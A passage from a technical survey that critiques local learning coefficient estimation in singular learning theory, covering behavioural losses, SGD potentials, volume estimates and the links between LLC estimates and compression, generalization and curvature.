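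*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) interprets temperature as a threshold on curvature, at γ/(nβ), without using modes. The two readings often agree, since a weight that matters in only one context out of a thousand tends to have low curvature. But curvature also depends on how the network stores what it has learned, and it differs greatly between equivalent minima such as (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the running example. A single value of nβ therefore doesn't correspond to one cutoff in the data, and changing γ moves the threshold too.

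Gordon and colleagues came closest to testing resolution experimentally. They measured susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, which describe how the loss on a particular token varies together with the loss of one attention head as the sampler moves. They grouped 780,000 tokens with similar susceptibilities and found 510 groups at nβ = 3, but only 288 at nβ = 0, where the sampler doesn't use the loss and only adds Gaussian noise. At nβ = 0, opening and closing quotation marks no longer fell into separate groups. Chen and Murfet's account predicts more detail at the higher setting. However, the experiment compares only two settings, one of which removes the loss, and a threshold on curvature could explain the result equally well.

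### Whether w0 has to be a minimum

The theorem doesn't require w0 to be a minimum of either loss. It compares two estimates with each other, and both could be negative. To read the estimate as the coefficient of simpler data, we also need w0 to be a local minimum of L_eff and the sampler to be accurate there. Chen and Murfet say they don't completely resolve the question, but they argue that if L_eff contains only the modes the network has learned, w0 is more likely to be a minimum of L_eff than of L.

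This reading is untenable when the gradient is large. Let g be the gradient of L at w0. If w0 is a critical point of L_eff, the gradient of L_eff is zero there, so the two gradients differ by |g|. A must then be larger than |g|, and Q must be at least about |g|. This makes the first term of the bound at least (nβ)²·|g|²/γ, which is exactly how much the gradient lowers the estimate under a strong pull. The theorem can therefore guarantee close agreement only where the gradient has little effect on the estimate.

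In the running example at w0 = (1, 0.5), the natural simplified data have a slope of 0.5 instead of 1, which makes w0 a minimum with coefficient 1/2. At nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the estimate is −3.2 for the real data and 0.18 for the simplified data. The theorem's bound on this difference is at least 21, which is large given that a model with two parameters can't have a coefficient above 1 at a minimum.

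The same difficulty arises at a checkpoint where the network is partway through learning a strong pattern. If the cutoff keeps that pattern, w0 is not a minimum of L_eff. If the cutoff drops it, the gradients of L and L_eff differ a lot, because the pattern produces the gradient. The account is more plausible on a plateau between two stages of learning, where the remaining patterns contribute little to the gradient.

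This reading also doesn't help with every way a network can miss a minimum. A network that has memorised noisy labels has picked up too much detail, so removing patterns from the true distribution won't turn its parameters into a minimum. Weight decay shifts w0 for reasons unrelated to the data's modes. w0 is always a minimum for the distribution given by the network's own predictions, but using that distribution amounts to choosing a behavioural loss and no longer involves a cutoff.

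### The missing test on a trained network

Chen and Murfet's only experiments are the decompositions of the Pile. They don't compute A or B for a network or compare LLC estimates on full and simplified data. Baker and colleagues build on the theory by writing each susceptibility as a sum of responses to individual modes. They then use the main patterns in a table of susceptibilities to separate the attention heads of a two-layer transformer by function. The method works whether or not the insensitivity theorem holds, so it isn't evidence for the theorem.

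A result from Ji and colleagues makes the theorem's conditions look harder to meet. In Pythia-1B, the usual pull lets the sampler move each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. A, B and M would then have to hold across a region full of networks that behave quite differently from the one at w0. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the loss had no visible influence on the samples, which followed the prior alone.

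Deep linear networks would allow a direct test. Their data also have modes, which are known exactly because they are given by the singular values of the true linear map. One could set a network's weights so that the product of its layers equals the true map without the weakest modes, then run the estimator at those weights on both the full and the simplified data. Hitchcock and Hoogland give a formula for the exact coefficient at any minimum of such a network, based on the ranks of the products of neighbouring layers, so the correct answer for the simplified data would be known. Varying nβ would show when each missing mode starts to affect the estimate. A success would still leave some doubt about transformers because deep linear networks, as Hitchcock and Hoogland note, don't show every kind of degeneracy that other models can have.

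## Loss functions for which the stopping point is a minimum

Chen and Murfet simplify the data in the hope that w0 becomes a minimum. Other methods move w0 to a true minimum, replace the loss, or measure a volume without taking its limit. A good method should produce a quantity that equals λ at true minima, varies with degeneracy, and is the same in any coordinates. The quantity also has to be computable for a large network.

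### Descending first

The most direct fix is to run gradient descent without minibatch noise from w0 until the loss stops falling, then estimate the LLC at the point it reaches. If w0 is already a true minimum, the descent doesn't move, so the result equals λ.

This works well when the loss is only slightly above its minimum. With η = 0.01 and batches of ten, minibatch noise leaves the loss in the running example about 0.001 too high, which lowers a learning coefficient estimate at nβ = 72,400 by 72. Two hundred noiseless steps remove almost all of that excess and typically change the network's slope by only about 3%.

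When w0 is further from a minimum, descent produces a different network. For example, small steps from (1, 0.5) lead to about (1.20, 0.83), which doubles the slope from 0.5 to 1. The estimate then describes a network that fits the data, although the network at w0 doesn't. If we descended from the end of stage LR1 in Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, the network would probably develop in-context learning on the way, because it did so in ordinary training. The curve of estimates would then no longer show most of the stages.

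The endpoint also depends on the method of descent. The loss w1²·w2⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 on the line w1 = 0 and 1/4 on the line w2 = 0. Starting from (0.8, 1), gradient descent with very small steps keeps 2·w1² − w2² constant, so it ends at about (0.37, 0), where the LLC is 1/4. Sign descent moves every weight at the same speed, much as Adam does, and ends at (0, 0.2), where the LLC is 1/2. Gradient descent also ends on the line w1 = 0 if we first replace w1 with the rescaled weight w1/2, so a change of coordinates can change which endpoint is reached, even though it doesn't change the LLC at any given point.

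If the loss is quadratic, finding the minimum takes less computation, because it lies at w0 − H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient and H the Hessian at w0. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to locate the minimum near a trained image classifier. The formula is safe to use only very close to a minimum. In the running example, it moves the weights from (1, 0.5) to (2, 1), which raises the loss from 0.25 to 1.

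Gradient descent cannot reach a minimum when a classifier's cross-entropy has none at finite weights, and without noise it never leaves an exact saddle. For a language model stopped early, descending to a minimum could take as much compute as the rest of training.

### Potentials that SGD might already minimise

Hoogland and colleagues suggest that their estimates are stable because training may keep a network in a "stably evolving equilibrium", at a critical point of some potential other than L. They connect this idea with Conrad Waddington's work on biological development.

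Every point w0 is a critical point of many functions, including |w − w0|², so the conjecture must include a rule for constructing the potential without using w0. The gradient of that potential should vanish at the checkpoints, and the potential's learning coefficient should match the estimates made with the ordinary loss. There is already a separate literature on what SGD minimises.

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, model SGD as a continuous process with temperature T = η/(2B), where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. They assume that the weights settle into a unique steady-state density ρ and define the potential Φ = −T·log ρ, so the most likely weights are the minima of Φ. If gradient noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point in weight space, Φ is the training loss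 up to a constant factor. Otherwise, the critical points of Φ can differ from those of the loss.

With one weight, the calculation is short. Let D(w) be the variance of a single sample's gradient. In the steady state, the downhill drift balances the spread caused by noise, which gives

Φ′(w) = (L_n′(w) + T·D′(w))/D(w)

Φ has zero slope where the slope of the loss equals −T·D′(w), so SGD spends most of its time slightly to the side of the minimum where D is smaller. If the loss is w²/2 and D is 1 + w near zero, the most likely weight is −T. Chaudhari and Soatto state that Φ doesn't depend on the learning rate or batch size, but under this formula it does whenever D varies with w.

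Even so, w0 would rarely be a critical point of Φ, because a single run of SGD ends at a random draw from the steady-state density rather than at its peak. If Φ is quadratic with d curved directions, its value at w0 exceeds its minimum by d·T/2 on average. Other accounts use the training loss instead of a second potential. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) treats the training loss as the energy, with a temperature that rises with the learning rate. Hennick and De Baerdemacker likewise derive a local steady state from the training loss, with a temperature that depends on the LLC. On these accounts, a nonzero gradient at w0 is partly an ordinary fluctuation.

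The steady state is also hard to define for large networks. Chaudhari and Soatto found that the rank of the noise covariance was only 0.3% to 2% of its dimension, so most directions receive almost no noise. When the covariance cannot be inverted, *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization* (2021) adds Gaussian noise to SGD and a weight penalty to the loss, but the potential then partly reflects those additions.

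Kunin and colleagues derived an explicit potential for linear regression trained with momentum. It has the same minimum as the training loss, but almost equal curvature in all curved directions when weight decay is small, because noise is stronger where the loss is steeper and the two effects cancel. They then continued training a ResNet-18 image classifier on ImageNet and found that its path spread about equally along two directions whose curvatures differed by a factor of about six, as predicted. Such a potential preserves λ at a quadratic minimum, since it has the same number of curved directions. But it doesn't help with a network that SGD leaves short of a minimum, because a point that isn't a minimum of the training loss isn't a minimum of the potential either.

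The two papers also disagree about how SGD moves in the steady state, though in both it never settles at a point. Chaudhari and Soatto predict closed loops, while Kunin and colleagues expect paths that never close, because the Hessian of a real network has many unrelated frequencies.

### The cost of finite steps

Another approach is to find a function on which infinitely small gradient steps would follow SGD's path. For full-batch gradient descent, this function is L_n + (η/4)·|∇L_n|² to first order in η. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives the extra term in four ways, one of which is to take a step forward and then a step backward, and measure how far the weights end up from where they began.

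The gradient of this modified loss is (I + (η/2)·H)·∇L_n, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian. It is zero only where ∇L_n is zero, unless H has an eigenvalue of exactly −2/η, which is −200 at η = 0.01. The modified loss therefore turns almost no stopping point into a minimum. At every minimum of L_n, it has the same learning coefficient λ as L_n, because near a minimum |∇L_n|² is at most a constant times the excess loss.

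Minibatches make more of a difference. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) replaces |∇L_n|² with the average squared length of the minibatch gradient, which includes the noise, and calls the result an entropic loss. It proves that this loss breaks almost every continuous symmetry of the original loss. Any symmetry that remains must leave the length of the weight vector unchanged.

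In the running example, the extra term on the hyperbola of minima is η/(2B)·(w1² + w2²), which acts like weight decay. The valley is no longer flat, and the positive branch has a single minimum near (1, 1), with slope 0.9995 if η = 0.01 and B = 10. SGD does drift towards this point, because each step multiplies w1² − w2² by 1 − η²·r², where r is the batch average of the prediction error times the input. At these settings the difference shrinks by a factor of e about every 50,000 steps. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) shows more generally that rescaling symmetries lead SGD to solutions where the noise is balanced.

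This drift is a problem for measuring degeneracy because the entropic loss curves upward in both directions at its minimum, which makes the coefficient 1 instead of 1/2. In a large network, every rescaling symmetry that the entropic loss breaks can add another 1/2. The new curvature along the valley is only 0.002, so it would hardly affect an estimate at nβ = 21.7 and γ = 1, but at nβ = 72,400 the estimate would be close to 1.

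The extra term is also too small to explain early checkpoints. At (1, 0.5), with Gaussian inputs, its gradient has length about 0.01, compared with 1.12 for the gradient of L. The two gradients also point in roughly the same direction, so they don't cancel.

The entropic loss has experimental support. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient grew when the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, and *Neural Thermodynamics* argues that only the entropic loss can explain this. That claim is too strong, since Defazio derived a similar rise from normalisation and weight decay.

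Some results identify such a potential more firmly. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves that SGD with randomly perturbed labels converges to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty on sharpness. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) finds a term like weight decay near a minimum. These results could describe the end of a long run. To test whether they extend to a transformer's early checkpoints, one could compute the gradients of the loss and the penalty on the full dataset and check whether they cancel.

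### Subtracting the linear term

The simplest potential with a critical point at w0 is the loss without its linear part:

L(w) − g·(w − w0)

Here g is the gradient of L at w0, which takes only one pass through the data to compute. At a true minimum g is zero, so the modification leaves the loss unchanged.

But subtracting the linear term doesn't change the Hessian, so w0 can become a minimum only if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. In the running example, that condition holds for slopes between 1/3 and 1. At the stopping point (1.1, 1), one eigenvalue is −0.2, and subtracting the linear term makes the point a saddle.

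Where adding the linear term gives a minimum, the coefficient can still be wrong. At (1, 0.5) the Hessian has eigenvalues 0.5 and 2, so the coefficient is 1, as though the network had no redundant parameter. Moving along the hyperbola w1·w2 = 0.5 doesn't change the original loss, but it does change the linear term, because the hyperbola bends away from its tangent. The coefficient is therefore 1 when the slope w1·w2 is just below 1, 1/2 when it is exactly 1, and undefined when it is just above 1.

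In the coordinates u = w1·w2 − 1 and v = w1, the loss is u², and subtracting its linear part at u = −0.5 leaves (u + 0.5)² plus a constant. The coefficient is now 1/2, for the same network and loss. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) concludes that there is no principled way to separate the gradient term from the curvature. This example shows why, since what counts as linear depends on the coordinates.

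### The behavioural loss

Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the gradient by comparing the network with itself. Their behavioural loss is the average squared change in its outputs:

L_B(w) = (1/n)·Σ |f_w(x) − f_w0(x)|²

The sum runs over n inputs x, and f_w(x) is the output of the network with parameter w. L_B is never negative and is zero at w0, so w0 is a global minimum of L_B whichever parameter is chosen as w0. Another parameter has zero behavioural loss only if it gives the same output as w0 on all n inputs. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two networks' predicted distributions. The paper on persona subspaces uses the KL version with an unmodified language model as w0, averaged over a fixed pool of text.

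In the running example, the KL version at (1, 0.5) is (w1·w2 − 0.5)². Its minima form the hyperbola w1·w2 = 0.5, and the coefficient is 1/2 with multiplicity 1. At the saddle (0, 0), the KL version is w1²·w2², so the coefficient is still 1/2 but the multiplicity is 2. For a regression with two slopes, whose loss is the bowl, the coefficient is 1 everywhere. The behavioural loss therefore distinguishes the two models at points where no method based on L near w0 could.

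It is also independent of coordinates, since a smooth, invertible relabelling of the parameters leaves the outputs unchanged.

If the network at w0 reproduces the true distribution, the KL version equals L(w) − L(w0), so its coefficient matches λ. Otherwise the two coefficients can differ, even at a true minimum. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the behavioural coefficient is at least as large as the ordinary one, because equal outputs imply equal loss. They compare only the parameters where each loss is exactly at its minimum, but the coefficient also depends on how fast the loss rises nearby.

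A one-weight model gives a counterexample. Its output is w²·x, the true output is −x, and the inputs have mean square 1. The squared loss is (1 + w²)², which has its minimum at w = 0. The excess loss over that minimum is 2w² + w⁴, so λ = 1/2. The behavioural loss is w⁴, so its coefficient is 1/4. The 2w² term comes from the error that remains at the best fit, and it makes the ordinary loss rise faster than the behavioural loss near w = 0.

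The standard sampler needs little change. We replace L_n with L_B, and the reference loss is zero, so the estimate is nβ times the average of L_B and can't be negative. At (1, 0.5) with γ = 100, this gives 0.18 at nβ = 21.7 and 0.50 at nβ = 72,400, while the ordinary estimates are −3.2 and −18,000. Minibatch gradients also vanish at w0, because the output there matches the original network's on every input. The only extra requirement is to compute or store the original network's outputs.

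There is good evidence that the sampler works in this setting. Lau and colleagues' deep linear benchmark used the true network's own outputs as labels, so the training loss at the true weights was the same as the behavioural loss. The close match with theory therefore supports behavioural estimates more directly than it supports ordinary estimates at unfinished checkpoints.

If a network fits its numerical targets exactly, its behavioural loss on the training inputs is identical to its training loss, so the coefficient may again reflect only the number of targets. Fresh inputs avoid this and are easy to get because they don't need labels.

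### What the behavioural loss leaves out

The behavioural loss doesn't use labels, so it doesn't measure whether the network is right. For example, the behavioural coefficient at (1, 0.5) is 1/2 whether the true slope is 1 or 5. An untrained network also has a behavioural coefficient.

Watanabe's formula for the Bayesian free energy combines λ·log n with the loss on real data to determine which of two solutions the posterior favours. The behavioural coefficient gives the corresponding penalty for hypothetical data labelled by the network at w0, and measures how precisely one must specify the parameters to reproduce that network. Using it in the free energy for real data would be wrong at a checkpoint short of a minimum, because nearby parameters have lower loss and dominate the integral. A rise in the behavioural coefficient would therefore show that the network's function had become harder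 to specify, but not that training resembled a Bayesian transition.

### A coefficient at a finite loss scale

An exact coefficient can also be too strict. SGD leaves small errors that nobody wants to count as part of the learned algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore keep the log-log slope of the volume but evaluate it at a chosen tolerance ε, without taking the limit:

λ(ε) = ε·(d/dε) log V(ε)

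They apply this to the behavioural loss and define the effective parameter count as N_eff(ε) = 2·λ_B(ε). If the loss is quadratic in k parameters and doesn't depend on the rest, the count is k. They conjecture that a description of the network without redundant parameters would need this many parameters to reproduce the network's behaviour to within the chosen tolerance.

The paper's example is the one-weight loss c²·w² + w⁴, where c is small. As the tolerance ε shrinks, λ(ε) rises from near 1/4, where the quartic term dominates, towards 1/2, where the quadratic term dominates. With c = 0.1, λ(ε) is 0.26 at ε = 0.01, 0.36 at 0.0001 and 0.50 at 0.000001. The change happens around ε = c⁴, where the two terms are equal. The paper gives c^(1/4), which must be a slip.

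In the running example at (0, 0), on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, λ_B(ε) is 1/2 − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)). The effective parameter count is 0.82 at ε = 0.0001 and rises slowly towards 1 as ε shrinks. The multiplicity doesn't affect the limiting coefficient, but it lowers the count at any practical tolerance.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not fix ε, but suggest basing it on the variation between networks trained from different random seeds. Choosing nβ for the sampler is a similar decision, since the sampler's average behavioural loss is about λ_B/(nβ). With a finite tolerance, λ(ε) also depends partly on the coordinates. It stays the same if we rescale the weights and the region together, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can alter it.

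### Volume at a fixed tolerance

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the volume V(ε) itself instead of its exponent. They choose a loss, usually the KL behavioural loss, and consider the neighbourhood of points that can be reached from w0 by a straight line along which the loss stays below ε. They measure its volume under the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the weights, because ordinary volume can be infinite, for example when an image network has weights attached to pixels that are always blank.

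The negative logarithm of this probability is roughly the information needed to specify the network's behaviour to within ε. It is defined at every checkpoint, but it isn't an estimate of λ. Multiplying the bowl's loss by 10,000 divides its volume by 10,000 and leaves λ at 1. The Gaussian measure also depends on the coordinates. With unit variance and small ε, the neighbourhood of (10, 0.1) has about 10²¹ times less probability than that of (1, 1), although both networks compute the same function.

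The straight lines also change the exponent. The valley around (1, 1) follows a hyperbola, so a line along its tangent leaves the low-loss region after a distance proportional to ε^(1/4). The region's width is proportional to √ε, so the area measured along straight lines shrinks as ε^(3/4), even though λ is 1/2. The table compares the exponents that the repairs give in small neighbourhoods.

| Method | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | Bowl at (0.5, 1) |
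|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descend, then measure | 1/2 | 1/2 | none, descent stays at the saddle | 1 |
| Subtract the linear term | 1/2 | 1 | none, still a saddle | 1 |
| Behavioural loss | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, m = 2 | 1 |
| KL cost along straight lines | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2, m = 2 | 1 |

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume for a network with d parameters by picking random directions, finding the distance r at which the loss reaches ε in each, and averaging r^d. This estimate is unbiased, but in so many dimensions a few directions with extremely large r account for nearly all of the volume, and a sample almost never includes them. They warn that the plain estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Favouring flatter directions, which they identify from Adam's running averages of squared gradients, raises the estimate considerably.

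For Pythia-31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate the probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of the trained one as about 1 in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits of a single-precision number. Some of the excess may come from weights that have grown far beyond their initial scale, and some may come from directions the sample missed.

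The comparisons between networks are more informative. Pythia's volume fell throughout training, quickly at first and then smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose also trained a 3.4-million-parameter image classifier to do well on its training data but badly on a held-out set. It ended with a smaller volume than a normally trained copy, as one would expect if overfitting takes more information. For much of training its volume had been larger than the copy's. The order switched at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation set and that held-out set also diverged sharply.

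They also varied ε and found that the volume of Pythia scaled as roughly ε^(d/2), as it would for a model with no degeneracy. They suggest that the KL cost may be less degenerate than the training loss, or that the Gaussian measure cuts off the flat directions. But the method would tend to give this exponent even if most parameters were redundant, because a random direction almost always has some component along a curved one, which makes r proportional to √ε and r^d to ε^(d/2). The flat directions would show up only in the rare samples that the estimate misses. Scherlis and Belrose propose a slower method that computes the volume using SGLD at a series of temperatures, which would also check their estimates.

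## What the estimates predict

Most published results use the standard estimator, often at checkpoints where the LLC is undefined. The estimate can still be useful there if it predicts something we can measure another way. Researchers have compared it with how much compression a network tolerates, how well it performs on new data, how sharply its loss curves, and when new structure forms inside it.

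### Compression

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects the learning coefficient to minimum description length, the principle that the best model gives the shortest description of the data. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a network architecture. The sender transmits a rounded set of weights, then the data in a code based on that network's predictions. Finer rounding makes the description of the weights longer and the encoded data shorter.

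They prove that there is a code of this kind that is longer than the ideal code, which uses the true distribution, by λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n plus a bounded remainder. This is the same penalty as in the Bayesian free energy. The proof assumes independent samples and a model that can represent the true distribution exactly.

The step from this theorem to practical compression is less rigorous. Quantization rounds every weight to one of a fixed set of levels, which divides weight space into cells of side h and volume h^d. Setting h^d equal to the volume of weights within ε of the minimum loss gives the number of bits needed per weight:

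b ≈ (λ/d)·log2(1/ε)

A cell can have the right volume and still not fit inside the low-loss region. In the running example at (1, 1), with ε = 0.0001, the formula allows cells of side 0.1, but the region is a strip about 0.014 wide, so the cells would have to be about ten times smaller. For a billion-parameter network with λ = 300 and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives an absurdly low 0.0000003 bits per weight. The experiments therefore test whether networks with higher estimates tolerate less compression, not whether the formula is right.

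Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. They excluded later checkpoints because training appeared to become unstable. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of levels that kept the loss within 0.5 of its original value. They then repeated the comparison with other kinds of damage.

| Method | Measured threshold | Relation to the LLC estimate |
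|---|---|---|
| rounding, with the range chosen to minimise loss | fewest levels | rises almost linearly over selected checkpoints |
| rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | fewest levels | rises, but fits a line less well |
| low-rank approximation of weight matrices | smallest fraction of parameters kept | mostly rises, but flat late in training at 6.9 billion parameters |
| noise proportional to each weight | most noise tolerated | mostly falls, as expected |
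| noise of equal size on every weight | most noise tolerated | mixed |

They also removed attention heads at random and retrained briefly, but the resulting loss curves were too uneven to give a threshold.

In the first row, straight lines fit with an R² of at least 0.98, but each line covers only a selected range of checkpoints. The paper describes the relation as linear in bits in one place and linear in the number of levels in another, although the formula predicts a line only for bits.

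Training time could produce much of this correlation. In most of these models the estimate rises steadily during training, and the paper's plots of compressibility against training step look much like its plots against the estimate. Two quantities that both rise smoothly usually fit a line well. For example, at steps 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on up to 64,000, the logarithm of the step and its fifth root have an R² of 0.99. A better test would compare networks trained for the same number of steps but with different estimates.

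The sampler settings raise another problem. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the estimates are in the hundreds. An estimate of 200 means the sampled networks' average loss is 6.7 above the checkpoint's, compared with a tolerance of 0.5 in the rounding test. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, so many of the sampled networks must have lost most of what they learned. This agrees with Ji and colleagues' finding that the usual pull lets the sampler move Pythia-1B's weights by several times their own size. If the sampled networks are about equally bad at every checkpoint, the estimate rises only because the checkpoint's loss falls.

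The gradient at the checkpoints probably matters less. A gradient of length 0.6 would lower the estimate by only about 1 at these settings, according to the strong-pull formula.

The mixed result for noise of equal size is harder to explain, because a sampler under a strong pull does little more than add such noise. Urdshals and colleagues suggest that changes in the weights' size during training affect this test. But the estimator's pull also works on a fixed distance scale, so those changes should affect the estimates too.

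### Performance on new data

In Bayesian learning, a smaller coefficient means a smaller expected error on new data. Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether this connection holds outside Bayesian learning. They looked for it in ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. In each experiment, they varied one training setting and ran five seeds for each value.

| Setting varied | Range | Other settings | Training steps |
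|---|---|---|---|
| learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| batch size | 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| momentum | 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, so training loss alone could not have distinguished them. The pattern held when Lau and colleagues repeated the learning-rate and batch-size experiments with momentum of 0.9. Stronger weight penalties also lowered the estimates.

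Lau and colleagues removed a few negative and divergent runs from the curves by hand. They say that this only widened the error bars.

The experiments show that the estimate responds to settings that improve generalization, but they don't show why. Training ran for 100,000 steps at every batch size, so the number of passes through the data increased with batch size, from 32 for batches of 16 to 2,048 for batches of 1,024. Momentum of 0.9 also acts much like a tenfold increase in the learning rate, so the first and third experiments partly test the same thing.

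Growing confidence may contribute too, because it flattens the cross-entropy loss once a network classifies every image correctly. In the single-weight example, log(1 + e^(−w)), the curvature falls from 0.0066 at w = 5 to 0.000045 at w = 10. A higher learning rate lets a network become more confident in the same number of steps, so it could lower the estimate without making any more weights redundant.

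In another experiment, Lau and colleagues trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on MNIST, 80 times with SGD and 80 times with entropy-SGD, which is designed to minimise the free energy around the current weights instead of the loss. As expected, the estimates were lower after training with entropy-SGD than with SGD. This is good evidence that the estimator responds to the property that entropy-SGD targets, but the experiment doesn't show that lower estimates improve performance on new data.

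The grokking experiment by Cullen and colleagues is more informative because it follows the same networks through training. They computed the estimates from training data alone, yet the average curve over 100 seeds closely followed the validation loss. Both rose and then fell, so steady growth with training time can't explain the match. The training loss had already dropped sharply by then, so the slope probably had little effect. But a simple measure of curvature rose and fell in the same way until grokking ended.

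### Curvature and flatness

The LLC estimator closely resembles a measure of flatness from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a model's error on new data by considering a distribution over parameters instead of a single setting. The flatness measure is the average rise in loss after adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every weight. For small σ this is about ½·σ²·tr H, where tr H is the Hessian trace. Lau and colleagues point out that, apart from the factor nβ, their estimator differs only in how it draws the weights. Its sampling depends on the loss, so the weights move less in steep directions than in flat ones.

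The table compares the two in the running example, with nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100. The PAC-Bayes measure is multiplied by nβ, and σ² is set to 1/γ so that both have the same spread in flat directions.

| Point | PAC-Bayes flatness | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| (10, 0.1) | 21.7 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.27 | −3.2 |

The first two points compute the same function, but the second is about fifty times sharper by the PAC-Bayes measure. The LLC estimate only doubles, and with a weaker pull it would be close to the true coefficient of 1/2 at both points. At (1, 0.5), the PAC-Bayes measure has the advantage of staying positive, because its noise is symmetric and uphill and downhill movements along the slope cancel on average. As the pull gets stronger, the LLC estimator's samples approach the same Gaussian noise, and the estimator loses its advantage under rescaling.

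Lau and colleagues rescaled two adjacent layers of a small network with rectified linear units by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimate stayed constant within sampling error. But they set the sampler's step sizes by hand to match each rescaling. In an ordinary trained network, nobody knows which rescaling to undo, so the sampler would have to learn suitable step sizes.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC estimate with curvature in their regression transformer, measuring curvature by the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues on a batch of 1,024 samples. In the first part of stage LR2, curvature and the estimate both rose. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the estimate kept rising. Both fell early in LR3, then curvature began to rise again around step 120,000. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

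That comparison favours the LLC estimate, because Hoogland and colleagues had used the LLC curve to define the boundaries. A fairer test would compare how well each measure matches changes in the network's behaviour. Hoogland and colleagues also argue, correctly, that LLC estimation scales better than computing the full Hessian, but one can estimate the trace and largest eigenvalues without the full matrix, using products of the Hessian with individual vectors.

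In Cullen and colleagues' grokking experiment, the Hessian trace and the LLC estimate peaked before the networks generalised, then fell together. After accuracy levelled off, the estimate kept falling to a plateau while the trace rose. The researchers suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network while sharpening the directions that still mattered.

Ordinary curvature could produce this divergence without any higher-order degeneracy. The trace sums the curvatures in all directions, but on a quadratic loss each direction can add at most 1/2 to the estimate. With their settings of nβ = 30 and γ = 5, if the curvature in one direction rises from 10 to 20 while the curvature in ten others falls from 0.1 to zero, the trace rises by 9 but the estimate falls by about 1.9.

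The curvature sum from the quadratic formula, Σ ½·nβ·h_i/(nβ·h_i + γ), would be a better baseline than the trace. It is half the effective number of parameters that David MacKay used in 1991. If it reproduced the LLC curves, the sampler would add little to what the Hessian already provides. Neither the transformer study nor the grokking study makes this comparison.

*NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* (Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) compares SGD with natural gradient descent (NGD) on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. NGD multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which matches the Hessian at a minimum that reproduces the true distribution. This gives larger steps in flat directions and smaller ones in steep directions. Across a range of network sizes, NGD ended with higher LLC estimates and a higher Hessian trace than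 SGD. During training, however, the LLC estimates levelled off while the trace kept falling.

They also varied a term that makes NGD behave more like SGD, and found that reducing it raised the estimates. In another test, they trained a network with SGD until its estimate stabilised, then continued training one copy with SGD and another with NGD. The estimate often rose under NGD while staying steady or rising more slowly under SGD. Raising SGD's learning rate a hundredfold did not raise its estimate, so they conclude that NGD steers networks away from degenerate regions and that larger steps are not the cause.

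Stability offers a simpler explanation. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD is unstable in any direction with curvature above 200. Ideal NGD rescales every direction to the same curvature, so it can settle in much sharper minima. Sharper minima would raise both measures. The learning-rate test doesn't rule out this explanation, because a higher rate makes sharp minima less stable for SGD.

### Structure inside the network

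It is harder to tell whether the estimate detects new circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, than whether it changes during training. In a critique posted in 2026, a researcher tested this in the toy model of superposition, a small autoencoder whose weight vectors form polygons. The researcher focused on a late jump, from about 1.81 to 2.00, in the weight matrix's effective rank, which measures how fully the weights use the two available dimensions.

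Only about a quarter of 20 runs with the same settings showed a clear plateau followed by a jump, and about a fifth stayed stuck in a worse solution. In the runs with a clear jump, the LLC estimate was higher at the midpoint of the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the network's features had appeared much earlier, around step 700. The critic concludes that the estimate reflected the change in rank, not the formation of features.

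The critic also varied sparsity, which in this model is normally the probability that an input is zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network keeps exactly two features and never has to fit more features than dimensions, so the critic expected the estimate to change little, but it drifted about three times as much as it did at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The critic attributes most of the drift to general changes during training and recommends using the LLC only alongside other measures, such as effective rank and the size of each feature's weights.

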